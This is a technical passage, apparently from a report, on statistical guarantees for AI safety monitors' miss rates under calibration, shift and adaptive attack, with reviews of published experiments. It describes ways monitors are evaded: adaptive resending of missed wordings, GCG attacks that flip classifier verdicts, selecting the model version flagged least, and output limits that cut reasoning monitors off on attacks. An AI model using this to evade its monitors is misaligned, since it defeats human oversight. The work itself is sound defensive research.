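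One of their solutions for a new customer is to draw one example at random from each existing customer and discard the rest. The examples kept are independent, and a dangerous item from a new customer is one more draw of the same kind, so the rank argument applies with the number of customers as n. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 customers, even if each could supply thousands of transcripts.

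Lee and colleagues keep all the examples but give every customer the same total weight. For a monitor, their rule picks the highest threshold for which

(sum of the miss rates at the K calibration customers) + 1 ≤ e(K + 1).

This is the condition from conformal risk control, with whole customers in place of single examples. At a 1% target with 99 customers, the monitor can't miss anything in the calibration data. With 199 customers, the miss rates on that data can average up to 0.5%. In a simulation with 50 calibration groups of five and a coverage target of 80%, this method and the one that keeps a single example per group both averaged close to the target, but coverage varied about 1.8 times as much from trial to trial with the single-example method.

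Dunn and colleagues also proposed a version without the "+ 1", but proved only that its error rate approaches the target as the number of groups grows. Lee and colleagues showed that in finite samples its error rate is at most e + (1 − e)/(K + 1). With 99 customers and a 1% target, that bound is 1.99%, almost double the target.

### The worst of 59 deployments

These guarantees for a new customer are averages over customers, so they allow a monitor to miss everything at one customer in 100. To limit how many customers get a bad monitor, a company can apply tolerance limits to the miss rates, treating each deployment as one measurement.

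Suppose the company keeps its monitor unchanged, picks 59 deployments at random, and measures the true miss rate in each one exactly. It can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all deployments have a miss rate no higher than the worst of the 59. The calculation is the same as for the 59 simulation runs in nuclear licensing, and it works for any distribution of miss rates. If the worst of the 59 is 4%, the company can publish a figure of 4%.

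In practice the company can't measure any miss rate exactly. Suppose that it tests n independent dangerous items from each of m random deployments, and the monitor catches them all. If more than 5% of deployments had a miss rate above 1%, a randomly chosen deployment would pass with probability below 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ, and all m would pass with probability below

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ)ᵐ.

The company needs this to be at most 5%, which gives these minimum tests:

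| Deployments tested | Dangerous items from each | Items in all |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 460 | 27,140 |
| 100 | 89 | 8,900 |
| 200 | 36 | 7,200 |

Going from 59 deployments to 100 cuts the number of items by two thirds, so a company with a limited labelling budget should spread it over many customers.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set a threshold with a similar aim. For a monitor, the company would apply the rank rule to each calibration deployment separately, and then apply it again to the resulting thresholds. With probability at least 1 − d, the monitor then catches at least a share 1 − e of the dangerous items in a new deployment. For e = 1% and d = 5%, this takes 19 deployments with at least 99 dangerous items each, and the company uses the lowest of the 19 thresholds. The method needs 19 deployments rather than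 59 because the 95% is an average over the calibration deployments the company might have picked.

Duchi and colleagues' method requires the deployments to be exchangeable but assumes nothing about how the items within a deployment relate to each other. Ten rewordings of one attack would therefore invalidate the binomial bound but not this method's guarantee. Duchi and colleagues also extend the impossibility theorem for single inputs to whole environments, showing that no useful guarantee can hold for each particular deployment without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

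A company will struggle to choose deployments at random, because customers who agree to share transcripts may differ from those who refuse. Most customers will also have very few real dangerous items, so the company has to stage some, and it then measures how well the monitor catches staged items rather than real ones. Even a perfect test sets no limit on the miss rate in up to 5% of deployments. A customer with unusual work, such as a laboratory that handles pathogens, has reason to suspect that its deployment is one of them.

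### How much a shift can raise the miss rate

A customer's traffic next year may not resemble its traffic this year. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can ensure coverage under an arbitrary new distribution. A company therefore has to assume some limit on how much the traffic will change.

One such limit uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. A miss is an event, so for a fixed monitor the miss rate can't rise by more than this distance. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of such distances. The bound is weak at low miss rates. If 5% of a customer's dangerous items are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, a miss rate of 1% can rise to almost 6%. The distance is also impractical to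 estimate without knowing the densities of both distributions, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

Another option is to limit how much more common any dangerous input can be in use than in calibration. If the limit is a factor of B, the miss rate in use is at most B times as high, because the miss rate is the total probability of the dangerous inputs that the monitor misses, and the probability of each one grows by a factor of at most B.

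With a calibrated miss rate of 1% and B = 20, the miss rate in use can be as high as 20%. The earlier example of a poorly covered language reaches this bound, because both the language's share of dangerous items and the miss rate were 20 times as high at one customer as in calibration.

To promise a 1% miss rate in use with B = 20, the company has to calibrate to 0.05%. That takes at least 1,999 dangerous examples for a guarantee that holds on average, or 5,990 for one that holds with 95% confidence, compared with 99 and 299 without any shift. The lower threshold will also cause more false alarms.

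In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) obtain both marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees for shifts with this kind of bounded ratio. They study whether a treatment helped a particular person when hidden factors may have influenced who received it. Instead of assuming one strength for these factors, they report the smallest strength that would explain away the evidence. A company could likewise publish the largest B for which its monitor still meets a limit, and customers could judge whether their traffic differs by more than that.

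Customers can't easily make that judgement. They may know how much of their traffic is in a given language, but B has to cover every dangerous input, including kinds that no one has thought of. A kind absent from the calibration source has no finite ratio. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead limits an overall distance between the two distributions, and describes estimating the expected size of future shifts as essential to its method. That estimate has to come from past or simulated shifts, so it is only useful if future shifts are no larger.

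### Reweighting the calibration examples

If a company knows how its traffic has changed, it can correct for that particular change instead of allowing for the worst one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight w, the ratio of how common that input is in use to how common it was in calibration. For a monitor, the p-value of "dangerous" becomes

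(W + w) / (V + w),

where w is the weight of the new output, V is the total weight of the dangerous calibration examples, and W is the total weight of those that score no higher than the new output. The monitor flags the output if the p-value exceeds e. When all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule. With the correct weights, the average miss rate in use is at most e. In a test where the researchers created the shift themselves and so knew the weights, reweighting raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, against a target of 90%.

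The new output's weight appears in both sums, so a monitor has to flag some outputs regardless of their score. With 999 dangerous calibration examples whose weights average 1, and a target miss rate of 1%, it flags every output with a weight above about 10. The calibration set contains too few examples of such outputs to justify letting any through.

Reweighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Take 1,000 dangerous examples, of which 20 are in the language that has become 20 times as common. Those 20 have a weight of 20 each and the other 980 have a weight of about 0.61. The effective sample size is about 120, so the true miss rate varies between calibration sets much more than it would with 1,000 equally weighted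 examples. (If language is the only thing that changed, calibrating each language separately avoids the need for weights.)

To use this method, a company must know the weights up to a constant factor. It can estimate them from its abundant unlabelled traffic, but only if two further conditions hold. First, the same input must be equally likely to be dangerous in both settings. Working code for breaking into a server may be harmless at a security firm that tests its own systems but dangerous in a public chatbot, and weighting the inputs can't correct for that. Second, the dangerous examples must come from ordinary calibration traffic. If hired testers wrote them, the company must know how common each kind of attack is among real attacks compared with the testers' attacks. To find out, it would need a good sample of real attacks, which it could use to calibrate directly.

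The weights are also difficult to estimate. Leong (2026) tried it on four safety classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, and the estimates collapsed for three.

### Inputs that someone selects

The attacker described earlier, who keeps resending a wording that works, causes an extreme shift. If a monitor misses 1% of calibration items and the attacker sends only items that it misses, those items are 100 times as common in use as in calibration. The bound on the miss rate is then 100 × 1%, or 100%, which is also the actual miss rate.

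An artificial example shows how much the result depends on the way a person makes repeated attempts. Suppose that dangerous items come in 100 equally common kinds, and the monitor misses every item of one kind and catches everything else. Its miss rate is 1%. Three people each make 1,000 attempts, and nobody stops them:

| How the person chooses | Chance of at least one miss | Average number of misses |
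|---|---|---|
| A random kind each time | 99.996% | 10 |
| One random kind, every time | 1% | 10 |
| A new kind after each failure, the same kind after a success | 100% | about 950 |

The usual formula for independent attempts, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, is right only for the first row. In the second row the attempts are perfectly correlated, so trying again does not raise the person's chance of a miss on average. In the last row each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. By the 50th attempt, each try has a 50% chance of a miss, although neither the monitor nor its measured miss rate has changed.

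The company has an advantage because the searcher's failed attempts raise flags. On average, the person in the last row triggers about 50 flags before the first success. If the company closes the account after the first flag, the chance of any success falls to 1%. This protection depends on two conditions that the miss rate doesn't measure: the company must link the attempts to one person, and that person must have no other way to learn about the monitor.

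Selection can happen without a human attacker or any intention to deceive. Suppose a company trains several versions of an AI model and keeps the one that its monitor flags least. That version may behave better than the others, or it may misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The company can't tell which from a miss rate measured on the outputs of earlier versions, because it has since selected for outputs that raise no flag.

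Corrections for shift generally assume that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts the standard setting, where the test distribution is fixed in advance, with "feedback" shift, where the test distribution depends on the data already drawn. A searcher causes feedback shift, because the inputs that get through depend on the threshold, and the threshold came from the calibration data. To reweight for this, the company would have to know how the searcher chooses each input.

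A company can still measure something useful by counting whole searches instead of inputs. Suppose 59 testers, drawn independently from some population, each spend a week trying to get a dangerous item past the monitor, and all of them fail. The company can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such searches would succeed. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 searches, all of which fail. The limit applies to people who have the testers' skills and time and work separately, but not to groups that share what they learn or attackers who are better equipped than the testers.

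### Correcting the threshold in use

If the company learned of each miss soon after it happened, it could adjust the threshold as it went along and would need few assumptions about the traffic. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by replacing the fixed target e with a working target a, which changes after every item:

new a = old a + g × (e − miss),

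where "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 after a catch, and g is a step size. Applied to a monitor's dangerous items, each miss makes the threshold more cautious and each catch relaxes it slightly. With e = 1%, a miss lowers the working target by 99 times as much as a catch raises it.

They prove that after T items, the share of misses differs from e by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (gT),

where a₁ is the starting value of a. The proof uses the fact that a can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the monitor flags everything once a is below zero. It puts no condition on how the data arise, so the bound holds even against an attacker who reacts to every change in the threshold.

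For low miss rates, the bound takes a long time to become useful. With a 1% target and their step size of 0.005, it is 199/T, so it ensures a miss rate of at most 2% only after 19,900 dangerous items. The method can also be disruptive. Two misses at the start lower the working target from 1% to 0.01%, and a monitor that uses the rank rule with 999 calibration examples then has to flag everything until it has caught 18 more dangerous items.

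The larger problem is that the update needs a label for every item, and missed items don't get one. Human reviewers look at flagged items, so the company learns which dangerous items the monitor caught but not which ones it let through. If the company updated only on the dangerous items it knew about, every update would record a catch, and the working target would keep rising. After 1,000 catches it would have risen from 1% to 6%, and the monitor would be missing more items because the company had never recorded a miss.

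Leong describes the failure of deployed safety classifiers as silent because labels typically don't arrive in real time, so a fall in accuracy produces no error signal. Without labels, a company can still track the distribution of scores, as Leong does, but a change in that distribution doesn't show whether the miss rate has changed. The miss rate can also change while the distribution stays nearly the same. If one item in 100,000 is dangerous, the monitor could start missing every dangerous item with almost no effect on the distribution.

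Several methods work with fewer labels. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) assumes that the true label appears only when the prediction set contains it, and allows for an adversary who adapts. The learner still receives a signal each time it makes an error, which a monitor does not. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online updating to labels that arrive with some probability at each step, which is closer to the situation of a monitor whose operator checks a random sample of traffic.

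*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, with a method that gets no feedback on whether the predictions it uses are right, and gives safety monitoring of language models as an example. The method sends a small random share of inputs to a human or a stronger model for labels, and uses them to estimate how well each candidate threshold would have done. With a million inputs and 32 candidate thresholds, it requests about 10,000 labels, and the expected share of correct predictions is no more than 4.7 percentage points below a chosen level.

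That guarantee concerns accuracy across all traffic, whereas a miss rate concerns only dangerous items. Even with the chosen level at 100%, the method guarantees only that at least 95.3% of predictions are right. If one item in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time while missing every dangerous item. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the adversary may know the classifier and the algorithm but fixes all the inputs in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each attempt.

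### Auditing unflagged items

The direct way to find misses is to check a random sample of the items the monitor did not flag. Suppose one item in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous items. A million items then contain ten dangerous ones on average, and the monitor misses 0.1 of them. About 90% of random audits of a million unflagged items would therefore find no misses.

An audit that finds no misses still rules out very high miss rates. With no misses in a million unflagged items, the company can be 95% confident that at most three unflagged items per million are dangerous. If it knows from reviewing its flags that the monitor catches about ten dangerous items per million, the miss rate is at most 3/(3 + 10), or about 23%. To lower this limit to 1%, the company has to check about 30 million unflagged items and find no misses. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly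 1% would pass that test only 5% of the time.

At one item per minute, a full-time reviewer would need about ten years to check a million items and about 300 years to check 30 million. A second AI model could check them much faster. But if it wrongly flagged even 0.1% of harmless items, it would send human reviewers 1,000 items from every million, and only about one in ten of those batches would contain a real miss. The second model may also miss the same items as the monitor, especially if the company trained both on similar data, and the audit would then underestimate the miss rate.

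The company can improve its odds of finding misses by checking more of the items that scored just below the threshold, then weighting each miss it finds to correct for the uneven sampling. This is efficient if most misses scored close to the threshold. It helps least with dangerous items that the monitor scores as thoroughly harmless, because the audit rarely samples them, and if one does turn up, its large weight dominates the estimate. Complaints and incident reports reveal some misses without sampling, but only those where somebody noticed the harm and traced it to the system.

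Planting 299 independent dangerous items in the traffic removes the need to search for real ones. But if the monitor catches all 299, that supports the usual 1% limit on the miss rate only for items like the planted ones. It doesn't show whether real dangerous items resemble the planted ones, which is what the audit was meant to find out.

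## Experiments with calibrated monitors

In published experiments, calibrated limits have mostly held when researchers drew the calibration and test examples from one shuffled pool. Some failed badly when the test examples came from other tasks or sources. Most experiments limit the false-alarm rate, because harmless examples are easier to collect than dangerous ones.

The same mathematics applies to false alarms and misses, with harmless and dangerous examples swapped. To limit false alarms, a company sets the threshold near the highest harmless score instead of the lowest dangerous one. Whether a false-alarm limit holds is therefore also evidence about limits on misses, though it is weaker evidence of whether a company can find suitable dangerous examples.

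### Tests on similar data

Schirmer and colleagues tested both marginal and calibration-conditional limits on false-alarm rates, using language models that solve mathematics problems and a separate model that scores each step of an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B got 26%. Over ten runs, the false-alarm rates were consistent with both guarantees. One version of a rival method, which accumulates evidence from step to step, exceeded its limit on Mistral's answers at targets of 5% and 10%. Its guarantee assumes the exact score distributions of right and wrong answers are known, but in practice the method has to estimate them.

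Ten runs are too few to check a confidence level closely. A procedure that fails in 20% of calibrations still has an 11% chance of no failures in ten independent runs.

In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues limit the miss rate instead, where a miss is a wrong answer that never sets off the alarm. Both rules again kept the rate within its target. At low miss rates the false-alarm rate was high, and it was higher for Haiku than for Mistral, which they link to Haiku's larger share of correct answers. That share can't raise the false-alarm rate directly, because the rate counts only correct answers, but it leaves fewer wrong answers to calibrate on. A thousand problems yield about 100 wrong answers from Haiku and 740 from Mistral. With 100, the monitor would have to flag everything to support a miss-rate limit below 3% at 95% confidence. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

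Schirmer and colleagues knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate. Later the same year, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, tested a calibration-conditional guarantee on misses. Their monitor is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt specifies which requests to block. Such a monitor often outputs only "block" or "allow", with no score to put a threshold on, so Jawad and colleagues adjust the prompt instead.

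In the simpler of the two procedures, an optimiser generates a pool of candidate prompts from training data. The procedure then uses held-out attacks to compute a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on each prompt's miss rate, dividing the allowed chance of failure by the number of candidates. It discards every prompt whose limit is above the target and picks, from the rest, the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. If no prompt qualifies, it returns none.

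The other procedure deals with the engineer who patches a monitor after each test and then reuses the test examples. It rewrites prompts in rounds and limits how much information from the held-out attacks reaches the search. For each new prompt, the procedure computes a limit from the training data and, if that limit is above the target, rejects the prompt without using the held-out attacks. Otherwise it computes the held-out limit as well. If the held-out limit is lower, the procedure returns only the training limit to the search, so the only new information is that the prompt passed. If it isn't, the procedure returns a rounded estimate and counts this against a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out. The final limit is valid even though each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

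Jawad and colleagues ran these procedures on four datasets of attacks, including prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The selected prompts consistently met the target miss rate on held-out attacks. Those attacks came from the same datasets as the calibration attacks, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who writes new attacks to get past the selected prompt.

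Under a marginal guarantee, a single calibration can produce an error rate well above or below the target, as happened with a watermark detector, which looks for a hidden statistical mark in an AI system's output. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports 20 random splits into 200 calibration and 800 test items, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The average rate was 4.84%, but single calibrations ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, so an operator who calibrated once could have ended up anywhere in that range. The standard deviation was 1.82 percentage points, close to the 1.7 points that the Beta-Binomial distribution predicts for the rank rule with these numbers.

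The agreement with theory is unsurprising, because random splitting makes the examples exchangeable. Such a test can reveal a programming error or careless treatment of tied scores, but not whether next month's traffic will resemble the calibration set.

### The cost in the other error rate

A limit on false alarms does not limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated monitors to limit false alarms on two datasets of harmful exchanges, and the limits held on both. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained on examples from the same dataset, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. The other dataset contained conversations in which Anthropic's testers had tried to provoke harmful replies. There the scores came from Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, and the monitors missed more than one in five unsafe conversations.

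The quality of the score matters more here than the calibration rule. In the mathematics experiment, Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words as the score, which takes almost no extra compute. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, monitors using these probabilities caught around half of the wrong answers, compared with over 90% when a separate model scored the steps.

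Coarse scores make the trade-off worse. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated three email classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a marginal guarantee that at most 1% of legitimate emails would be flagged as phishing or spam. When prompted for a probability, GPT-4o returned only ten distinct values, which left few places to put a threshold. In the test, the calibrated threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails, far below the 1% limit, and caught only 56% of the phishing and spam. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way caught 89% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails.

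In a variant where GPT-4o's answers varied from run to run, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. The share of unwanted emails caught rose from 29% to 73%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. A company using such a coarse score to limit misses rather than false alarms would have the reverse problem, because lowering the threshold by one step could flag many more harmless items.

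Bista and colleagues also use their results to argue for calibrated thresholds over tuned ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the tuned threshold had a false-alarm rate of 4.0% against a target of 1%, while the calibrated one had 0.8%. Random variation can't explain such a large gap between the tuned threshold's rate and its target. The tuning set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, and if the threshold had flagged at most 1% of them, a rate of 4% on 3,911 similar emails would be about ten standard deviations away. Either the two sets of emails differed or the tuning rule mishandled tied scores. In both cases, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of a formal guarantee when there are thousands of examples, because the rank rule and careful tuning then choose nearly the same threshold.

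*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a system that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. On one benchmark, the tuned threshold had a failure rate of 31.7% against a limit of 30%, and the calibrated one had 28.0%. The 31.7% figure comes from roughly 670 questions, so the excess of 1.7 points is within ordinary sampling error.

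### A certified limit that failed on new tasks

Gao calibrated monitors that read a language model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The monitors had a different job in each of four settings: recognising high-stakes inputs, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, and predicting whether a web agent would fail at its task. Gao set each threshold with the binomial bound, at 95% confidence. At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the main activation monitors had these results:

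| Setting | Negative calibration units | Certified limit | False-alarm rate in test | Share of positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 8.8% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 8.9% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Web tasks | 23 | none | n/a | n/a |

The last setting had too few examples to set a threshold. In the others, no monitor caught at least 80% of positives at both the 5% and 10% targets, the minimum Gao had set beforehand for a useful monitor.

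The planted instructions came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, when about four would be typical. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. This calculation allows for an unlucky calibration set, so the two distributions probably differed. A monitor that read only the text and one that combined both sources each raised 15 false alarms.

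The sets can't have differed dramatically, since the agent, the attack and the benchmark stayed the same and only the user tasks changed. Clustering may have contributed, because Gao kept all cases with the same user task together when splitting the data. If such cases get similar scores, 100 cases amount to fewer than 100 independent draws. A company that calibrates the monitor on one customer's tasks and deploys it for another customer would be making a larger change than the one between these sets.

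A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at a particular threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the same setting, Gao's monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction.

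If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 would correspond to catching about 64% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But AUROC averages over all pairs of examples, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. Each case also had ten attempts, and Gao counted a false alarm for the case if any of its harmless attempts reached the threshold, which pushes the threshold up further. Even with equal-width bell curves, an AUROC of 0.92 would be poor for limiting misses, because a miss rate of 1% would come with a false-alarm rate of about 63%.

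A monitor with a higher AUROC can also do worse at the threshold that matters. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained the monitor to do well specifically at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms.

The results for planted instructions also depended heavily on how attempts were counted. When Gao counted only one of the ten attempts and recalibrated, the share of positives that the text-based monitor caught at the 10% target ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt it was. Some of that spread comes from small samples, since a single attempt may include only a dozen or so positives. At the 5% target, the monitors caught positives in only one of the benchmark's four task groups, a simulation of the messaging service Slack, and an overall rate would not have shown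 this.

If the classes had been swapped, this test would have been too small to support a useful upper limit on the miss rate. If a monitor catches all of 38 independent dangerous cases, that result can support a limit of 7.6% at 95% confidence.

### Detecting and correcting a shift

Gao's limit failed without warning that the data had changed. Leong tested whether a company could notice such a change from the scores alone and then correct for it. The study covers four safety classifiers: two small text classifiers (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two built on language models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). For each, a detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a calibrated amount.

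Leong ran 800 simulated streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). In 694 of them (86.8%), the detector succeeded, raising an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change. A revised version of the study lists 19 corrections, including fixes to the detector's code, but rerunning all 800 streams changed the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

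This is an easy version of the problem, because the traffic switches from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. When Leong mixed shifted prompts into harmless ones in a simulation, the same kind of detector detected the shift 80% of the time only if shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic. A detector that accumulates small deviations reached the same success rate with 4% shifted prompts, after about 930 prompts. Neither would detect a change confined to very rare dangerous items.

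When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong used conformal prediction with a target of 90%, meaning that the set of labels it produces for each prompt should contain the right one 90% of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the set contained "harmful" only 40% of the time for DeBERTa and 18% for Llama Guard, with the other two classifiers in between. A set without "harmful" is a miss unless it is empty, in which case the method abstains.

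Shift is only part of the explanation. Leong calibrated only on harmless prompts, so the 90% target never applied to harmful ones, even before the change. Some of the paraphrases were also not harmful, because the model asked to write them had refused and its refusal stayed in the data. Such refusals made up 14% to 20% of the paraphrases in a sample that Leong checked.

After the alarm, the system tried to restore coverage by reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new traffic. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers with which each safety classifier represents a prompt. For three of the four safety classifiers, this simple classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every calibration example looked completely unlike the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the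 weights were all equal, the correction had no real effect. A low effective sample size is the usual warning sign, but here it was 300 out of 300, the best possible value.

The perfect separation was at least partly due to overfitting. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into two halves. Using Text-Moderation's representations, the simple classifier still told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did little better than guessing on new prompts. Each prompt's representation contained more numbers than there were prompts, so the classifier could always find some pattern that separated the two groups.

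With each prompt's representation compressed to 32 numbers, coverage on known jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. A company would have to choose how many numbers to keep without labels from the new traffic, so it couldn't check which choice restores coverage. DeBERTa's weights did not collapse, but reweighting raised its coverage on paraphrases only from 39.5% to 78.5%, well below the target.

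### Averages over subjects and prompts

Limits can also fail for part of the traffic even when the traffic has not shifted. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, then used a filter to remove doubtful claims. A filtered biography counted as a success if it contained at most three false claims. They compared ordinary conformal calibration with their group-conditional method over 200 random splits, each with 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing.

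Ordinary calibration has a marginal guarantee, and its error rate varied with how often people had viewed the subject's page. Even after filtering, biographies of obscure people were substantially less reliable. The model had probably seen less text about them in training. The group-conditional method kept the error rate close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

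The rarest group, people whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month, made up only 1.5% of the data, too little to affect the overall error rate much. It also provided only about 88 examples for calibration in each split. The test shows that the group's error rate is right on average over 200 splits, but a company that calibrated only once could get a rate noticeably above or below that average.

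A finer breakdown would give each prompt its own bound. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. This is useful for rare failures. If a prompt leads to an unsafe response once in a million times, a test with ten responses will almost certainly find none, and a naive estimate of the risk would be zero.

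One method trains a model to predict, for each prompt, a lower bound on how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. It then calibrates these predictions on other prompts, aiming for bounds that hold for 90% of new prompts. Thoroughly testing every calibration prompt would take too much computation, so the method randomly chooses which ones to test in depth and uses weights to correct for that selection. The experiment used the small model Llama 3.2 1B, about 99,000 sentence beginnings from a dataset on toxic language, and roughly 30 million generated responses. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts, whatever the calibration budget.

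Each prompt gets its own bound, but the guarantee is calibration-conditional and still averages over prompts, so a tenth of them may have bounds that are far too high. Davidov and colleagues warn that a user can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. Unfortunately, this limits an obvious use of the bounds, choosing which prompts need less checking.

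The proven guarantee is also weaker than the 90% target, because it is the target minus a margin that shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows. With the roughly 19,900 prompts in this experiment and 95% confidence, the guarantee is at most about 87%. If the largest allowed bound is ten times the average number of responses per calibration prompt, that figure drops to about 72%.

The largest allowed bound in this experiment was below 2,400 responses. For a prompt with a one-in-a-million risk, the correct bound would be about 105,000, so the method could not have distinguished that prompt from one forty times as risky. The five runs all used the same split of the data, so they show how much the results vary with the random generation of responses, but not with the choice of calibration prompts.

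### Attackers, labels and scale

Few of these experiments include an attacker who reacts to the monitor. Leong is the main exception, and there the miss rate on harmful prompts depended mostly on the type of attack. An automated attack called GCG uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that changes its verdict when added to a prompt. Leong ran it against DeBERTa on 100 harmful prompts, and it changed the verdict on 47 from "unsafe" to "safe". Attacks based on fixed templates succeeded 1% of the time, and a language model that kept rewording the request succeeded on one prompt in 30.

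The drift detector rarely caught GCG attacks. Leong ran it on DeBERTa's scores for 22 successful attack prompts, and it missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because GCG is designed to make harmful prompts score like harmless ones. Comparing DeBERTa with a second classifier, Text-Moderation, worked much better. Forty-nine prompts got past DeBERTa, including two it had scored as safe before the attack, and disagreement between the classifiers exposed 46 of them. But in a separate test with two closely related versions of a larger DeBERTa model, Leong let the attack use the internals of both classifiers, and 6 of 13 prompts got past both.

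Calibration also assumes that the monitor returns a score. Some language models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so a tight output limit can cut them off before they give one. With a limit of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Leong got no valid scores from three such models in 100 attempts each. Software that treats an empty reply as a low score would let everything through. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with attack strings attached. A company that tested limits only on harmless prompts could therefore choose one that cuts the monitor off mainly on attacks.

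The labels in these studies often came from other models. Davidov and colleagues relied on an automatic toxicity classifier. In a second experiment by Cherian and colleagues, on medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether reference answers supported its claims. Labels like these may be good enough for a target of 10%, but at 1%, small labelling errors can account for most of the measured miss rate. If 1% of the examples labelled "dangerous" are really harmless, a perfect monitor has a measured miss rate of 1%, and lowering that rate means flagging harmless items.

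Most of the targets were much higher than 1%. Gao used 5% and 10%, Leong used 10%, and so did Davidov and colleagues. Bista and colleagues tested a target of 1%, but for false alarms, where they had 2,000 legitimate emails to calibrate on. Checking a 1% limit on misses at 95% confidence takes at least 299 fresh dangerous examples for each calibrated monitor, and checking that 95% of calibrations succeed would require repeating this test for dozens of independent calibration sets.

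Most of the monitored models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and several studies used models with one to eight billion parameters. These models' failures are easy to produce in bulk, which makes calibration experiments practical. Mistral-7B, for example, gets three in four mathematics problems wrong, and small models readily complete toxic sentences. A company that monitors a much more capable agent for sabotage may have no genuine examples of it, and none of these experiments calibrated a monitor on that kind of behaviour.

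## What AI companies' safety documents report

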